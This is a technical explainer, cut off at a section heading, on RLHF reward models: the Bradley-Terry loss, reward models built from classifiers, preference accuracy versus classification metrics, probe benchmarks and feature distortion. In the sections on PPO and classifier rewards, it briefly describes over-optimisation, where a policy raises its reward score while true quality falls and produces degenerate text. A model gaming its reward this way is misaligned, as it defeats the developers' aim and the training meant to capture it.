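# Reward models built from classifiers: preference accuracy, retained classification ability and policy training

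## How reward models are trained and where classifiers come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as writing a good summary. Most people can read two summaries and say which is better. Developers collect thousands of such comparisons between the system's outputs and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and response a single score. They then train the system itself, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of this procedure.

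OpenAI developed the now-standard method of training language models with reward models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled four continuations of each text from the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 and paid labellers to pick the best. They fitted a reward model to these picks and used it to train a copy of GPT-2. They used about 5,000 picks to make continuations more cheerful or more vivid, and up to 60,000 for summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI later applied the same pipeline to a much wider range of requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, which the policy first learned to imitate, and ranked candidate answers to another 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement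 learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

A reward model is useful because it can score text that human labellers never read. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes, each of which needed a score, but had at most 60,000 human judgements.

One way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, so developers can use the method to test a reward model with little compute before any reinforcement learning.

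Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes responses that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each update so that one batch of responses cannot move the policy far from the version that generated them.

With a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, PPO maximises $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$, where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, ρ is the model it started from and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. This limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

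Besides scoring responses, a reward model can supply the starting weights for PPO's value function, a separate network that estimates how much reward a half-finished response will go on to earn. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value function this way. It used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training at 175 billion was unstable and gave the value function a worse start. The way developers build a reward model can therefore affect the policy through these weights as well as through the scores.

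### The Bradley-Terry loss

Comparisons contain no scores, only winners and losers, so fitting a scoring network to them takes a model of how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, sets out the derivation. Suppose each item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = e^{r_i}, and the probability becomes

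$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, written σ, applied to the difference between the two scores. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the labeller really made:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

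with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Take a chosen response with score 2 and a rejected one with score 1. The difference is 1, the preference probability is 1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other response, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Training nudges the scores apart or together to bring the average loss down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

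In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the first response a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and so do scores of −1 and −2. Because the scores have no natural zero, OpenAI had to set one for InstructGPT's reward model. Before reinforcement learning, it shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

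The two OpenAI projects used variants of this loss. Ziegler and colleagues had four options per question, so they used a four-way version, which divides the exponential of the winner's score by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 heavily overlapping pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch fixed this. Overfitting is a persistent concern with this kind of data, and Lambert says the usual practice is to train for one pass through the comparisons.

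### Backbone and head

A language model has a stack of layers, called the backbone, that turns text into a vector of features, and a final layer that turns those features into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a scalar head, a new layer with a single output. The model takes the prompt and response together as input, and the head turns the features at the last token into the score. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward construction, describes this as one of the two mainstream designs. The other is the generative reward model, which produces its judgment as text.

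GPT-2's features at this size are a vector of 1,280 numbers, so the head that Ziegler and colleagues added has about 1,280 weights, on top of the 774 million in the language model. They set the head's weights at random and took the rest from the language model because the reward model "needs to understand language". Five thousand picks might be enough to teach a network which of two sentences is more cheerful, but not to teach it English as well.

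They also tried using one network as both policy and reward model, with separate heads. This would save computation, and the reward model might improve along with the policy it scores. They could not make it work. The policy trained on two million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 human judgements, so they could maintain performance on both tasks only by repeating the human data many times, which made the reward model overfit. They therefore kept two networks, and each time they retrained the reward model they started again from the original GPT-2 with a new random head. Sharing a backbone is difficult when one task has far more data than the other, and the amounts of class labels and comparisons are often just as unequal.

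### What a classifier brings

In one sense, every scalar reward model is a classifier, and the usual software for one resembles a text-classification module with a single output. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on generative reward models, labels the scalar kind "Trained as Classifiers", and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats scalar reward modelling as a classification task. In both papers, the classification is a choice between two responses. In a narrower and more useful sense, a classifier learns from labels on single items, such as whether a text is toxic or an answer is correct.

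Many classifiers already exist before anyone collects preference comparisons for a reward model. Companies run safety and toxicity filters, which give the probability that a message breaks a rule. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a caption, so it can partly serve as a reward model for image generators. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists ImageReward and PickScore as reward models of this kind.

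Correctness checkers for mathematics go back to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to mark solutions to school problems as right or wrong. Lambert classes later checkers as "outcome reward models" and distinguishes them from preference models trained on right and wrong answers. A checker learns from each solution separately and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one and applying the Bradley-Terry loss instead produces an ordinary preference model whose comparisons come from an answer key.

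Models that predict quality ratings, for example from 1 to 5, come closest to predicting preferences. But ratings can be inconsistent. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for ratings out of ten and stopped because good labellers used the scale differently and their ratings drifted as the policy changed.

Like a preference model, a two-class classifier uses the logistic function σ, but it applies the function to each item's raw score rather than to the difference between two scores. With the scores from the earlier example, a safety filter would rate the first response 88 per cent likely to be safe and the second 73 per cent. Subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry probability at 0.73 but lowers the filter's figures to 27 and 12 per cent, so it now labels both responses unsafe. Preference training does nothing to keep a classifier's scores on the right side of its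 threshold, which is one of several ways it can cause forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill through later training.

A classifier's score can also be used directly as the reward, without collecting comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues did this, mainly as a test bed. They trained a small network to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log odds of "positive" as the reward for continuing passages from novels. Without the KL penalty, the policy produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily". With the penalty, it wrote proper sentences, but in 77 per cent of contexts labellers preferred the output of a policy trained on 5,000 human picks.

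Human comparisons clearly won, but the result is limited evidence about classifiers. The review classifier was a six-layer network, far smaller than the GPT-2 behind the human-trained reward model, and it was trained on product reviews but had to score fiction. The judges also came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the winning model. No one fine-tuned the classifier on those choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have made a good starting point.

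### Three routes

Developers who have both a stock of class labels and a stock of comparisons can combine them in three ways.

Sequential training starts with a classifier, either newly trained or off the shelf, and fine-tunes it on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* criticizes the mismatch between pretraining, which teaches a backbone to predict tokens, and the different task the backbone has to perform once a reward head is added. This mismatch is a reason to start from a classifier, whose backbone has already partly adapted from continuing texts to assessing them.

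OpenAI started InstructGPT's final reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The InstructGPT paper attributes this choice to "mostly historical reasons" and reports similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on contractors' answers. This is early evidence against the idea that any labelled training will help a reward model, though the paper gives no figures for the comparison. Those datasets also have little to do with what makes a reply helpful, so starting from a classifier trained on something closer to the preference at stake might still work better.

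Joint training starts from a general pretrained model and fits preference data and classification labels at the same time, typically with two heads on a shared backbone and a weighted sum of the two losses. The data for this may already exist. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers and, on the same screen, labeled them for problems such as violent content or harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

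The remaining option is to keep separate models and combine their scores when the policy trains, such as by adding them or using one to limit the other. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta built one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes training a reward model and a "cost model" for harm in each of three rounds. Meta's safety model learned from human preferences rather than class labels, so this option does not require a classifier. A classifier can still be one of the models, since no later training changes its weights.

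The alternative to all of these routes is a reward model trained on comparisons alone, which papers often describe as trained "from scratch". They mean that training starts from a general pretrained model that has not yet been trained on either the class labels or the comparisons, and almost never from random weights. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the work of Ziegler and colleagues, qualifies the phrase: "from scratch (or rather, from the GPT‑2 starting point)". In its plainest form, such a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook to which Lambert's chapter belongs, illustrates. Many reward models start instead from an instruction-tuned version, so whether the starting model has been trained on neither task can be a matter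 of degree.

The network a reward model starts from affects how it scores answers after training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the base model, which was either Meta's Llama 3.2 3B or Google's Gemma 2 2B, both instruction-tuned. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and Gemma-based models words about love and friendship. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but levelled off about a third of the way through training and did not close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed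 after that many. One-word answers test only a narrow part of a reward model's behaviour, and the models in these runs were small. Still, if that many comparisons do not reliably remove what a network learned in general pretraining, there is little reason to expect them to remove what it learned from a round of training on class labels.

Starting a reward model from a classifier may help or hurt, depending on what the classifier learned from its labels. A backbone trained to detect toxicity may have features that are useful for learning from preference comparisons, or it may have lost distinctions, such as those of tone or usefulness, that toxicity labels never required. The training routes can also rank differently depending on whether one measures how well the reward model predicts human choices, how well it still classifies, or how good the trained policy is. No study found so far compares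 the routes on all three measures with base model, data and compute held equal, so the evidence is partial and each result depends on what the experiment held fixed. The question is whether training one network on both labels and comparisons works better than training separate networks, and if so, in what order.

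## What preference accuracy and classification performance measure

Preference accuracy depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt a reward model scores higher. Classification performance depends on how each response's score compares with a fixed threshold or with the scores of responses to other prompts. A reward model can therefore have perfect preference accuracy and still classify responses badly, even if the people who compared the responses always preferred the safe one.

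### Perfect preference accuracy, poor classification

Suppose a reward model doubles as a safety filter, with any score above zero counting as "safe", and gives four responses these scores:

| | Safe response | Unsafe response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | −4 | 3 |

The safe response has the higher score on both prompts, so preference accuracy is 100 per cent. But the filter passes both responses to prompt 1 and blocks both responses to prompt 2, so its classification accuracy is 50 per cent. Raising the threshold to 4 increases that accuracy to 75 per cent. No threshold classifies all four responses correctly, because the unsafe response to prompt 1 scores higher than the safe response to prompt 2.

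The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well scores separate two classes across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of safe responses that the filter passes against the share of unsafe responses that it passes, as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. In this example, the model scores the safe response higher in three of the four possible safe-unsafe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

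Subtracting 4 from both scores on prompt 1 and −2.5 from both scores on prompt 2 gives scores of 1 and −1 on the first prompt and 1.5 and −1.5 on the second. Classification is now perfect and the AUC is 1. The gaps are still 2 and 3, so the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.13 on the first pair and 0.05 on the second. The original and shifted models are therefore equally good by the standard of preference training, even though only the shifted one is a good filter.

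*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Every response to a prompt receives the same offset, so the differences between their rewards stay the same. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected for the same reason. Offsets that ruin a classifier can therefore be harmless to the policy, at least in theory. In practice, PPO only approximates the optimum, and large offsets give its value function more to learn.

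Perfect preference accuracy guarantees very little about classification. If every prompt has one safe and one unsafe response, classification accuracy is at least 50 per cent at any threshold, because the safe response can't score below the threshold while the unsafe one scores above it. The AUC is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n) for n prompts, which is 0.75 for two prompts, as in the example, but only 0.505 for a hundred.

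The problem comes from comparing responses only within a prompt. When comparisons link all the items, as matches link the teams in a league, a Bradley-Terry model determines the scores up to a single constant added to all of them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this constant by making the scores sum to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in a reward model the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about whole domains: if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

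A neural network can't set each prompt's offset independently, because it computes all its scores from shared features. A reward model that starts from a good classifier also starts with roughly the right offsets, but whether they drift during preference training has to be tested. *RewardVerse* (2026) provides some evidence of displaced scores in video reward models. It compared six existing models with human ratings after converting all scores to a scale of 1 to 5. Most models' scores fell in a narrow range or were far from the human ratings. VideoReward's scores were mainly low, while many of VisionReward's were near the top. The conversion may account for some of this, and the ratings did not concern safety, but the results are a reason not to read meaning into a raw score.

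Developers can determine the offsets by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) found no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argued on theoretical grounds that comparing across prompts is better. Class labels can also set the zero point, as in Safe RLHF's cost model. However, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy case in which the ranking objective pushes a response labelled safe onto the unsafe side of zero.

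### Perfect classification, poor preference accuracy

Conversely, a classifier can label every response correctly and still get many preference pairs wrong. For example, it might give all safe responses one score and all unsafe responses a lower one. If people always prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, it orders every pair with one of each correctly. When both responses belong to the same class, their scores tie, and breaking ties at random gets half of these pairs right. If 60 per cent of the test pairs are of this kind, the classifier's preference accuracy is 40 + 30 = 70 per cent.

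The classifier's preference accuracy depends heavily on the test set. It would be 90 per cent if 20 per cent of pairs were in the same class, and 50 per cent, the same as chance, if all of them were. Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator treats ties. A common formula counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. Under that formula, the classifier gets 40 per cent when 60 per cent of pairs are in the same class.

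Pairs in which both answers belong to the same class are common when annotators choose between two flawed answers. One comparison in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, begins with a user who wants to prank a "nerd" at school. The chosen answer suggests tricking someone gullible out of a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. A safety filter should block both, so its labels would not distinguish between them.

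Real classifiers rarely produce exact ties, because they output probabilities. A filter might give one safe answer a 99 per cent probability of being safe and another 95 per cent. This ranks the first answer higher, but the ranking may have nothing to do with which answer is more useful. Guard models, the classifiers that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs, can classify answers well but rank them poorly.

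The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one of its limitations. The model gives each of two tied responses a preference probability of one half, so every tied pair has a loss of 0.69 whichever response the annotator picked. Fine-tuning on such pairs pushes the classifier to separate scores that training on class labels had kept close.

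### Which metrics change when scores move

Published results use several classification metrics. For a safety filter, the class to detect is usually "unsafe". Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the filter flags at a given threshold, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. In the first worked example, with the threshold at zero, the filter flags one of the two unsafe responses and one safe response, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. After the shift, all three metrics are 1.

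Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities lie from observed frequencies. The usual method sorts predictions into bins, such as all those between 70 and 80 per cent, and computes

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - f_b\big|,$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N the total, p̄_b the average stated probability in the bin and f_b the frequency with which the predicted event happened. A filter is well calibrated if about 75 per cent of the responses it rates 75 per cent safe are safe.

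A second kind of calibration concerns a reward model's preference probabilities. Among pairs where the model gives one response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response 73 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) formalised this for rankings of any length and applied it to reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy, so the most accurate model will not always be the best calibrated.

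The metrics respond differently to changes in the scores:

| Metric | Add one constant to every score | Add a different constant for each prompt | Multiply every score by a positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Bradley-Terry loss; calibration of preference probabilities | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| AUC across prompts | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged |
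| Accuracy, recall and F1 at threshold zero | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Calibration of class probabilities | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Doubling all the scores, for example, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises a preference probability of 0.73 to 0.88, but keeps the responses in the same order. Preference accuracy and AUC depend only on order, so no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify the better response. Correct order is enough for best-of-n sampling. In PPO with a KL penalty, however, doubling the scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty coefficient β, so scale matters unless the developer adjusts β to match.

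*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that using a reward model as a safety gate requires an extra calibration layer to turn its scores into probabilities. A layer that takes only the score as input can correct a uniform shift or a wrong scale, but not offsets that differ between prompts. In the worked example, it would have to give the unsafe response with a score of 3 a lower probability of being safe than the safe response with a score of −1, while still giving a score of 5 a higher probability than a score of −4.

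Papers also differ in what they treat as the class. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports three metrics for ten models on HH-RLHF. The best text-only model had a pairwise accuracy of 0.72, an AUC of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.72. The classes are "chosen" and "rejected", so all three metrics measure preference prediction, not whether a model can tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

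### How disagreement limits preference accuracy

A reward model gives one ordering per pair, so it can't match every annotator when they disagree. If a share q of annotators prefers response A, the model matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability at most max(q, 1 − q), which it reaches by ranking the majority's choice higher. The average of this maximum over the test pairs is the highest expected preference accuracy any model can reach.

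If every pair splits annotators 80 to 20, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is 80 per cent. Two annotators picked at random would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of pairs, so a model can predict people's choices better than they predict one another's. If a model scores 75 per cent on this test set, its 25 per cent error rate overstates how often it is wrong, because at least 20 of those 25 points are unavoidable for any model.

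The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators will sometimes disagree. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each response has a true value and that each annotator judges it with a personal bias. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer one response equals the Bradley-Terry probability. When the true values differ by 1, 27 per cent of annotators will pick the response with the lower value, so even a reward model that always ranks the two responses correctly will match only 73 per cent of the choices.

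Researchers can raise the ceiling by asking several people about each test pair and scoring models against the majority's choice, or by leaving out contested pairs. They can also lower it by choosing pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. Comparing preference accuracies across test sets is therefore risky, and comparing them with classification scores is riskier. A model with 72 per cent preference accuracy and 90 per cent classification accuracy might be closer to its ceiling on preferences than on classification.

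Annotator inconsistency may limit preference accuracy less than disappointing results suggest. Oprea and Bâra describe HH-RLHF's annotations as subjective and inconsistent, but their best model's pairwise accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.83 when they gave it four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. If that gain holds up, at least 11 percentage points of the original shortfall came from the model rather than the annotators.

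### Three meanings of "retained"

Researchers can use three tests to check whether a model still classifies after preference training, and the same model may pass one and fail another.

One way to test retained classification ability is to reattach the old classification head to the updated backbone and run the classifier's original test set. The result matters most to a developer who wants to keep using the network as a filter without retraining anything. The test is demanding because the old head relies on particular features. If preference training moves the toxicity signal from one feature to another, the old head fails even though the backbone still encodes toxicity well.

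A new linear probe avoids this problem. Researchers freeze the updated backbone and train a new linear layer on the class labels, so the layer can use class information even if the backbone now represents it differently. A good result doesn't prove that the backbone kept anything it learned as a classifier, because a general language model that never saw the labels in training might support an equally good probe. Measuring retention requires comparing the result with probes on the classifier before preference training and on the general model it came from.

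The remaining test uses the reward score as the classifier and measures its AUC or its accuracy at some threshold. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used a reward model this way to grade small language models. The model's scores typically ran from −10 to 3. After inspecting samples by hand, the researchers counted responses to harmful prompts as harmless at −3 or above and responses to ordinary prompts as helpful above −2. A threshold of zero would have marked every harmless response between −3 and 0 as harmful. The researchers also needed a different threshold for each kind of prompt, as one would expect if the zero level varies.

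The old head and the reward head are normally both linear layers on the same features, so if either separates the classes, some linear probe can do at least as well, given enough data to train it. A probe can also separate the classes when a head doesn't. In the first worked example, suppose one feature of the backbone holds the shifted scores (1, −1, 1.5 and −1.5), another holds the prompt's offset (4 or −2.5), and the reward head adds them. The reward score gets 50 per cent of the labels right at threshold zero, while a probe that reads only the first feature gets all of them right.

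### MRMBench

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of probe results for reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a linear probe can recover six properties of a response from a frozen reward model: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades harm from 0 to 3, and the other labels come from HelpSteer, which rates responses from 0 to 4. The researchers merged these grades into two classes for an easy version of the benchmark and three for a hard one. They trained each probe for one pass over about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested it on about 1,000.

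Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Harmlessness, easy | Harmlessness, hard | Six-task average, easy | Six-task average, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 62.0 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 87.3 | 79.6 | 67.0 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 68.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 50.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 45.5 | 74.4 | 44.4 |

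GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B is a reward model built on the baseline in the top row. Its probe scored more than ten points higher on harmlessness than the baseline's, which suggests that preference training can make class information easier to recover. It is unclear whether the comparison isolates the effect of preference training, because the paper's appendix describes the baselines as having had none, while a sentence in the main text describes them as trained on preference data. MRMBench also doesn't measure forgetting directly, because Huo and colleagues didn't start with classifiers and probe them before and after preference training.

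The six-task averages deserve little weight. RM-Gemma-2B and an unrelated reward model built on OpenLLaMA 3B have identical scores on the easy versions of harmlessness (54.5 per cent), helpfulness (71.7) and correctness (74.5), most likely because both sets of probes gave every response the most common label. On complexity, where 87 per cent of the training examples are "basic", most reward models, including RM-Gemma-2B, score close to 91 per cent. RM-Gemma-2B averages 74.4 per cent on the easy version, less than a point below the Llama baseline, even though its probes may have learned nothing. Harmlessness is the most reliable of the easy tasks because its two classes are nearly equal in size.

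A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing. RM-Mistral-7B did better on the three-class harmlessness task than on the two-class one. A probe that can sort responses into severe, minor and no harm can also sort them into harmful and harmless by merging the first two classes, so the two-class probe evidently missed information that was there. One possible reason is that a single pass through the training data at a batch size of 128 gives a harmlessness probe only about 95 updates, at a low learning rate.

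Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how good a policy becomes. They trained ten reward models, using two sizes of Llama and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They then measured the trained policy's win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the policy before PPO. For each of the six properties, accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench had a correlation above 0.8 with the win rate on that property. The correlation with the win rate on overall quality was 0.89 for MRMBench, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, which both measure preference accuracy. Averaging the MRMBench and RM-Bench scores raised the correlation to 0.92.

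These correlations are encouraging for probes, but ten models are too few to show that probes predict policy quality better than preference accuracy does. The 95 per cent interval around RM-Bench's correlation of 0.78 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.95, which includes MRMBench's 0.89. The ten reward models also differed only in size and amount of data. More data probably improves both probe results and policy quality, so the two would correlate even if recoverable class information did not improve the policy.

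In a separate experiment, Huo and colleagues used this information during policy training. They grouped the reward model's features for labelled responses into clusters, one set for each of the six properties. During PPO they skipped any response whose features lay far from every cluster, because they expected the reward model's score for it to be unreliable. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3 to 62.5 per cent, while skipping the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3. The win rates come from a single training seed, but the random control makes it unlikely that training on fewer responses alone produced the gain.

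## Why fine-tuning a classifier on preferences can damage it

Fine-tuning on preferences can damage a classifier even if no comparison contradicts its labels. The preference loss changes the backbone to improve the reward, and the classification head depends on the same backbone.

### Interference between two heads

A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the backbone is a matrix W that turns an input x into features Wx. The classification head c gives the class score c·Wx, and the preference head p gives the reward p·Wx. The gradient of the reward with respect to W is the matrix $px^\top$, so an update of size s that raises the reward of x replaces W with $W + s\,px^\top$. The classifier's score on another input z then changes by

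$$c \cdot (s\,px^\top)z = s\,(c \cdot p)(x \cdot z).$$

The product c·p measures how much the two heads rely on the same features, and x·z measures how much the two inputs have in common.

Let W be the identity matrix, c = (1, −1), p = (0, 1), x = (1, 2) and z = (2, 1), with a positive class score meaning "safe". Before the update, the class score of z is 1, so the classifier labels it safe. An update of size 0.3 raises the reward of x from 2 to 3.5. It also changes the class score of z by 0.3 × (−1) × 4 = −1.2, to −0.2. The classifier now labels z unsafe, although the update did not use z or any class label and did not change c.

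The interference disappears if either product is zero. With p = (1, 1), the heads are orthogonal, and the class score of z stays at 1 even though the update changes W by more than before. With the original p and z = (2, −1), the inputs are orthogonal, and the features of z don't change.

A real comparison produces an update of the same form. Here x is the chosen input's vector minus the rejected input's vector, and s is the learning rate times the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. Whatever the two inputs share, including the prompt, cancels out. If two harmful answers differ only in tone, the update changes the classifier's output only for inputs whose vectors have some component along that difference.

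Interference can also help the classifier. If people prefer safe responses and the two heads rely on similar features, preference updates can further raise the class scores of other safe responses. Initializing the preference head from the classifier's own head makes c·p strongly positive, which strengthens interference whether it helps or harms. Over thousands of updates, opposing changes largely cancel, but a consistent preference can change the classifier substantially.

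A new random head starts out almost orthogonal to the old one. With 1,280 features, as in the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03. But training also moves p towards whatever features predict people's choices, and if people care about safety, those will include features that the safety classifier uses.

Deep networks aren't linear, but the calculation holds approximately for small updates. The product (c·p)(x·z) becomes the dot product of the reward's gradient on x and the class score's gradient on z, both taken with respect to the shared weights.

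### Random heads and distorted features

In the linear model, an update on x changes the features of z by s(x·z)p, so features change for inputs that resemble the training data and stay the same for unrelated inputs. The old head therefore still works on unrelated inputs, but the new preference head can perform badly on them because it has learned to use the changed features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call this feature distortion and trace it to the new head's random initialization.

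In a numerical version of their two-dimensional toy case, suppose the correct output for an input (a, b) is 2a + 2b, and the pretrained backbone computes the single feature a + b. A head with a weight of 2 would then be correct for every input. Suppose also that every training input has b = 0. Linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only the head, learns the weight of 2.

If the developer instead trains both parts in tiny steps, starting from a head weight of 0, the head ends at about 1.25 and the feature at 1.60a + b. The network still fits the training data perfectly, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But for the input (0, 1), it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. The head stopped growing too early because the feature also grew, but only in the direction of the training data. Starting from the probe's head avoids this error because the training loss is already zero, so neither part changes.

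Kumar and colleagues proved that a two-layer linear network's error on out-of-distribution inputs, those from a different source than the training set, stays above a positive bound throughout full fine-tuning, so early stopping can't eliminate the error. The proof assumes that the pretrained features are nearly ideal and that the test inputs vary in directions the training data don't cover.

They also tested the idea on deep image classifiers. In one benchmark, the model learned to classify sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over six training datasets and ten out-of-distribution test sets.

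| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was two points more accurate than probing on familiar inputs but seven points less accurate on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. Probing first and then fine-tuning gave the best average accuracy on both. Even when they used out-of-distribution accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent for probing.

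Fine-tuning does better than probing when the theory's conditions fail. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles its training set, fine-tuning scored 92.3 per cent and probing 82.7. Fine-tuning also scored higher on unfamiliar animal images, 71 per cent to 66, when the backbone came from a weaker pretraining method.

The measured changes in features support the explanation less strongly than the accuracies do. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar inputs by 0.0167. Familiar inputs moved more, as predicted, but in the linear theory features do not move at all in directions absent from the training data. Probing first reduced both distances almost twentyfold, which is better evidence that the random head causes much of the movement.

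Feature distortion differs from forgetting. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model could perform its new task on new kinds of input, not whether it could still perform an old task. In a reward model built from a classifier, distortion would mainly lower preference accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, while forgetting would lower classification accuracy.

### Whether distortion carries over to reward models

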